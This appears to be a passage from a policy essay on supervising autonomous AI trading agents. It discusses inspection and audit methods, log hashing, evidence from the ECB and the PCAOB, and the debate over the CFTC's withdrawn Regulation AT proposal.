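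The quickest test may be for an inspector to sit beside the trader and ask her to stop clicking for ten minutes, during which the agent would normally send about 40 orders. If small orders keep reaching the exchange, the agent can send them without her. The firm might switch off the timer before the visit, so the inspector should also compare that day's trading with the previous week's. A sudden return to 400 large orders on the morning of the inspection would be suspicious.

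Checking only a sample of orders can miss a change that has just begun. If 5% of orders lack approval, a random sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing none of them (0.95²⁵). When the order records and the approval log are both complete, a computer can compare every order with the log, so there is little reason to sample.

At the developer, an inspector could compare approvals of changes to the training code with the code's history and the jobs that ran on the company's chips. However, the company controls all these records, and no exchange holds a copy. As a partial remedy, the company could send the regulator a hash of its logs each day. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, but if the company later alters an entry, the file will no longer produce the same hash. Hashing can't prevent the company from writing a false entry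 originally.

### What inspections and audits find

Bank supervision offers the best evidence of what inspectors find in complicated models. Between 2017 and 2019, the European Central Bank and national supervisors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, according to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). They examined models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need, all of which supervisors had already approved. The investigations produced more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, and supervisors rated roughly 30% of them as highly severe.

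The ECB estimated that the resulting corrections would raise the banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine their capital requirements, by about €275 billion, or 12%. Some findings reflected differences in how countries had understood the rules rather than careless modelling, but the inspectors still learned things that weren't in the banks' earlier applications.

The review covered models that banks had declared, so it gives little evidence of how often inspectors would find a hidden one. It also lasted from the start of preparation in 2016 until 2021, and an AI developer would have replaced its models several times in that period.

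How often inspectors visit matters as much as what they can read. Suppose hiding an agent is worth $2 million a year to a firm, inspectors visit one firm in 20 each year, and a visit exposes the agent 80% of the time. The firm then has a 4% chance of exposure each year, so concealment is unprofitable only if the penalty exceeds $50 million. If inspectors visited every firm each year, a penalty above $2.5 million would be enough. A register helps because inspectors can choose firms whose orders have changed in unexplained ways.

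Outside auditors can share the work of checking firms, but someone has to check the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects financial audits. Its staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits inspected in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025. A faulty audit doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

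The rate at the four largest audit firms fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Chance alone would produce such a drop about once in 14,000 times, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). The post suggests that inspectors became more lenient after the government replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, but describes this as speculation. The 2025 rates at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still 34% and 33%, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

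Auditors of AI systems would face similar pressures because they would depend on their clients for fees. A clean report would be worth little if nobody checked their work. They would also lack the long-established standards that financial auditors use to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Regulation AT and the objections to inspection

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed *Regulation Automated Trading*, known as Regulation AT, which would have required automated trading firms to keep their source code. The first version would also have required firms to open the code to any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department, according to LexBlog.

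After industry protests, the CFTC's revised *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) added safeguards. Staff would need a majority vote of the commissioners to see a firm's code, through a subpoena or a new procedure called a special call. Firms would have to keep their code, records of changes and activity logs for five years. About 50 firms would have to register for the first time, according to an estimate in Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal*.

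*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) objected mainly that a special call would deprive firms of due process, whereas a firm can challenge the scope and timing of a subpoena before handing over its trade secrets. Giancarlo added that a special call would be no faster than a subpoena, since both needed a vote. Risk Desk (2016), a trade newsletter, reported that he had established at the hearing that the CFTC's market oversight staff had never sought source code.

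The CFTC replied that it usually uses subpoenas to investigate suspected violations, whereas its oversight staff might need to understand a disruption that broke no law. This argument is stronger for undisclosed AI than it was for the trading programs of 2016. If an agent starts acting without approval, nobody may have grounds to suspect an offence, so a regulator that had to wait for suspicion might never examine the firm's use of it.

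Giancarlo also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Hackers had recently taken 21.5 million personnel records from one federal agency, and a former employee of a bank regulator had lost two memory sticks holding thousands of its files. He suggested that officials read the code on the firm's premises or on computers without an internet connection. The CFTC said it could do both but did not require either in the rule. Requiring these precautions would have met much of his objection with little added burden.

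Other critics said that the CFTC's staff wouldn't understand the code, or that code without context can't explain a trade. The CFTC responded by adding activity logs to the proposal. The nonprofit Better Markets, which supported access to the code, argued that reconstructing a manipulative algorithm from market data alone was an "impossible task".

An inspector would probably learn less from an AI agent's source code than from an older trading program's. The agent's code might be a few hundred lines that send news to a model and pass on its answer, while its behaviour depends on the model and its instructions. To check whether anyone approved a particular day's orders, an inspector needs a log of order numbers, approvers' names and times. The log reveals far less about the firm's strategy than the code would, and reading it doesn't require a specialist in machine learning. A regulator that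 asked for approval logs first would avoid much of the dispute over trade secrets.

Regulation AT would not have guaranteed such logs, because it would have required firms to keep the logs they produced in the ordinary course of business but not to produce any. A firm that never recorded approvals would have had nothing to hand over, so a rule aimed at autonomous systems would have to require firms to record them.

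A trading firm that bought its system would have been responsible for handing over the supplier's code, but suppliers said they wouldn't share it. A fund that rents a language model today is in the same position, but it can keep its own record of its prompts, the model's outputs and what happened next.

Firms also complained about cost. Giancarlo said that commenters had estimated much higher costs than the CFTC had, and a trade association expected the changes to take several years. The Mercatus Center's *The Potential Effects of Reg AT* warned that relying mainly on enforcement would make firms less willing to cooperate. AI inspections carry the same danger, because regulators need honest firms to explain systems that are new to everyone. This is a reason to treat a timer that a firm found and reported much more leniently than one it hid.

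CFTC commissioners voted 3–2 in June 2020 to drop the proposal. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) specifically rejects compulsory access to source code without a subpoena. In place of the proposal, the CFTC proposed three principles that would require exchanges to prevent disruptions, control the risks of electronic orders and report significant failures. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who dissented, thought the unpopularity of a few provisions was no reason to discard the rest.

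### Are existing controls enough?

The majority at the CFTC believed regulators should set goals for controlling risk and let exchanges choose the methods. The FMSB, which writes standards for financial firms, makes a similar case about AI, arguing that the risk comes more from the scope and complexity of the task than from the technique. Limits on price, order size and total position are outside the AI and can block a bad order whatever produced it. The FMSB also expects practical limits on explaining how complex models work internally, so it wants firms to monitor what the models do.

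This argument is convincing for runaway orders, which a disclosure form would not stop. In the worked case, the agent can send orders of almost $100,000 without approval. If it sent ten a second, all in the same direction, and staff took five minutes to stop it, it could trade nearly $300 million. An independent $20 million limit on its position would stop it in about 20 seconds, even if nobody knew about the timer.

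A rule about "AI" also has to define the term. A Senate Homeland Security Committee report (2024) found that hedge funds and regulators use unclear and inconsistent terms, which may complicate audits of how people review AI systems. Regulators could avoid this by asking firms about approval instead. The rule would then cover thousands of conventional programs, so the register would need to record which systems learn or use a language model, and regulators would again have to define some of these terms.

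Existing controls fail in other ways. US brokers already had to have risk controls when Knight Capital had its accident, and the SEC charged the firm with breaking that rule. A limit on order size would not have revealed the altered models at Two Sigma. Firm-level limits also can't prevent forty funds from selling together, because each fund can stay within its own limits. To see that danger in advance, a supervisor would need to know which firms rely on the same model, which is one of the facts Meng and Chen want recorded.

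The law firm Sidley (2024) argues that UK rules don't depend on the technology a firm uses, so they probably already cover AI systems that trade on exchanges. But complying with them is difficult. Firms must have a "full understanding" of their trading algorithms, including those they buy, and must report trades they reasonably suspect of being abusive. If staff can't tell why a model traded, they may not recognise abuse.

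In April 2026 US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which the FMSB had cited in February as part of a sound basis for governing AI. The new version, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and banks face no supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The regulators said they would soon ask for information about how banks use these systems.
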